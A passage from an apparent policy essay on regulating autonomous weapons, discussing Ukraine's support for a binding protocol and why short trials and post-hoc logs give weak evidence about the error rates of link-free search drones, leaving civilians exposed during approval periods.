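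Ukraine's position offers some support for this. It was among the states that backed a binding protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying The Guardian's reporting. A government at war evidently doesn't see every international limit as a threat to its defence. But Ukraine risks little by supporting a treaty while Russia is blocking it, so its position is weaker evidence of how it would act if a rule deprived it of a useful weapon.

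The reply works well for target lock and for interceptors over empty fields, where testers can learn a lot from a short trial and a mistake is unlikely to hurt a civilian. It is much weaker for drones that search without a link. Suppose a unit launches 100 of them in 30 days and investigators can establish what 50 of them attacked. Even 50 correct attacks would rule out only error rates of about 6% or more, and the other 50 drones may have made errors in places that investigators couldn't reach.

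The official would then have to decide, with little evidence and perhaps in the middle of an offensive, whether to renew approval for a weapon the unit had come to rely on. A log would also come too late for anyone killed during the first 30 days. In a town where civilians still live, a fast approval would in effect make them part of the trial, without making the drone any better at telling their vehicles from military ones.
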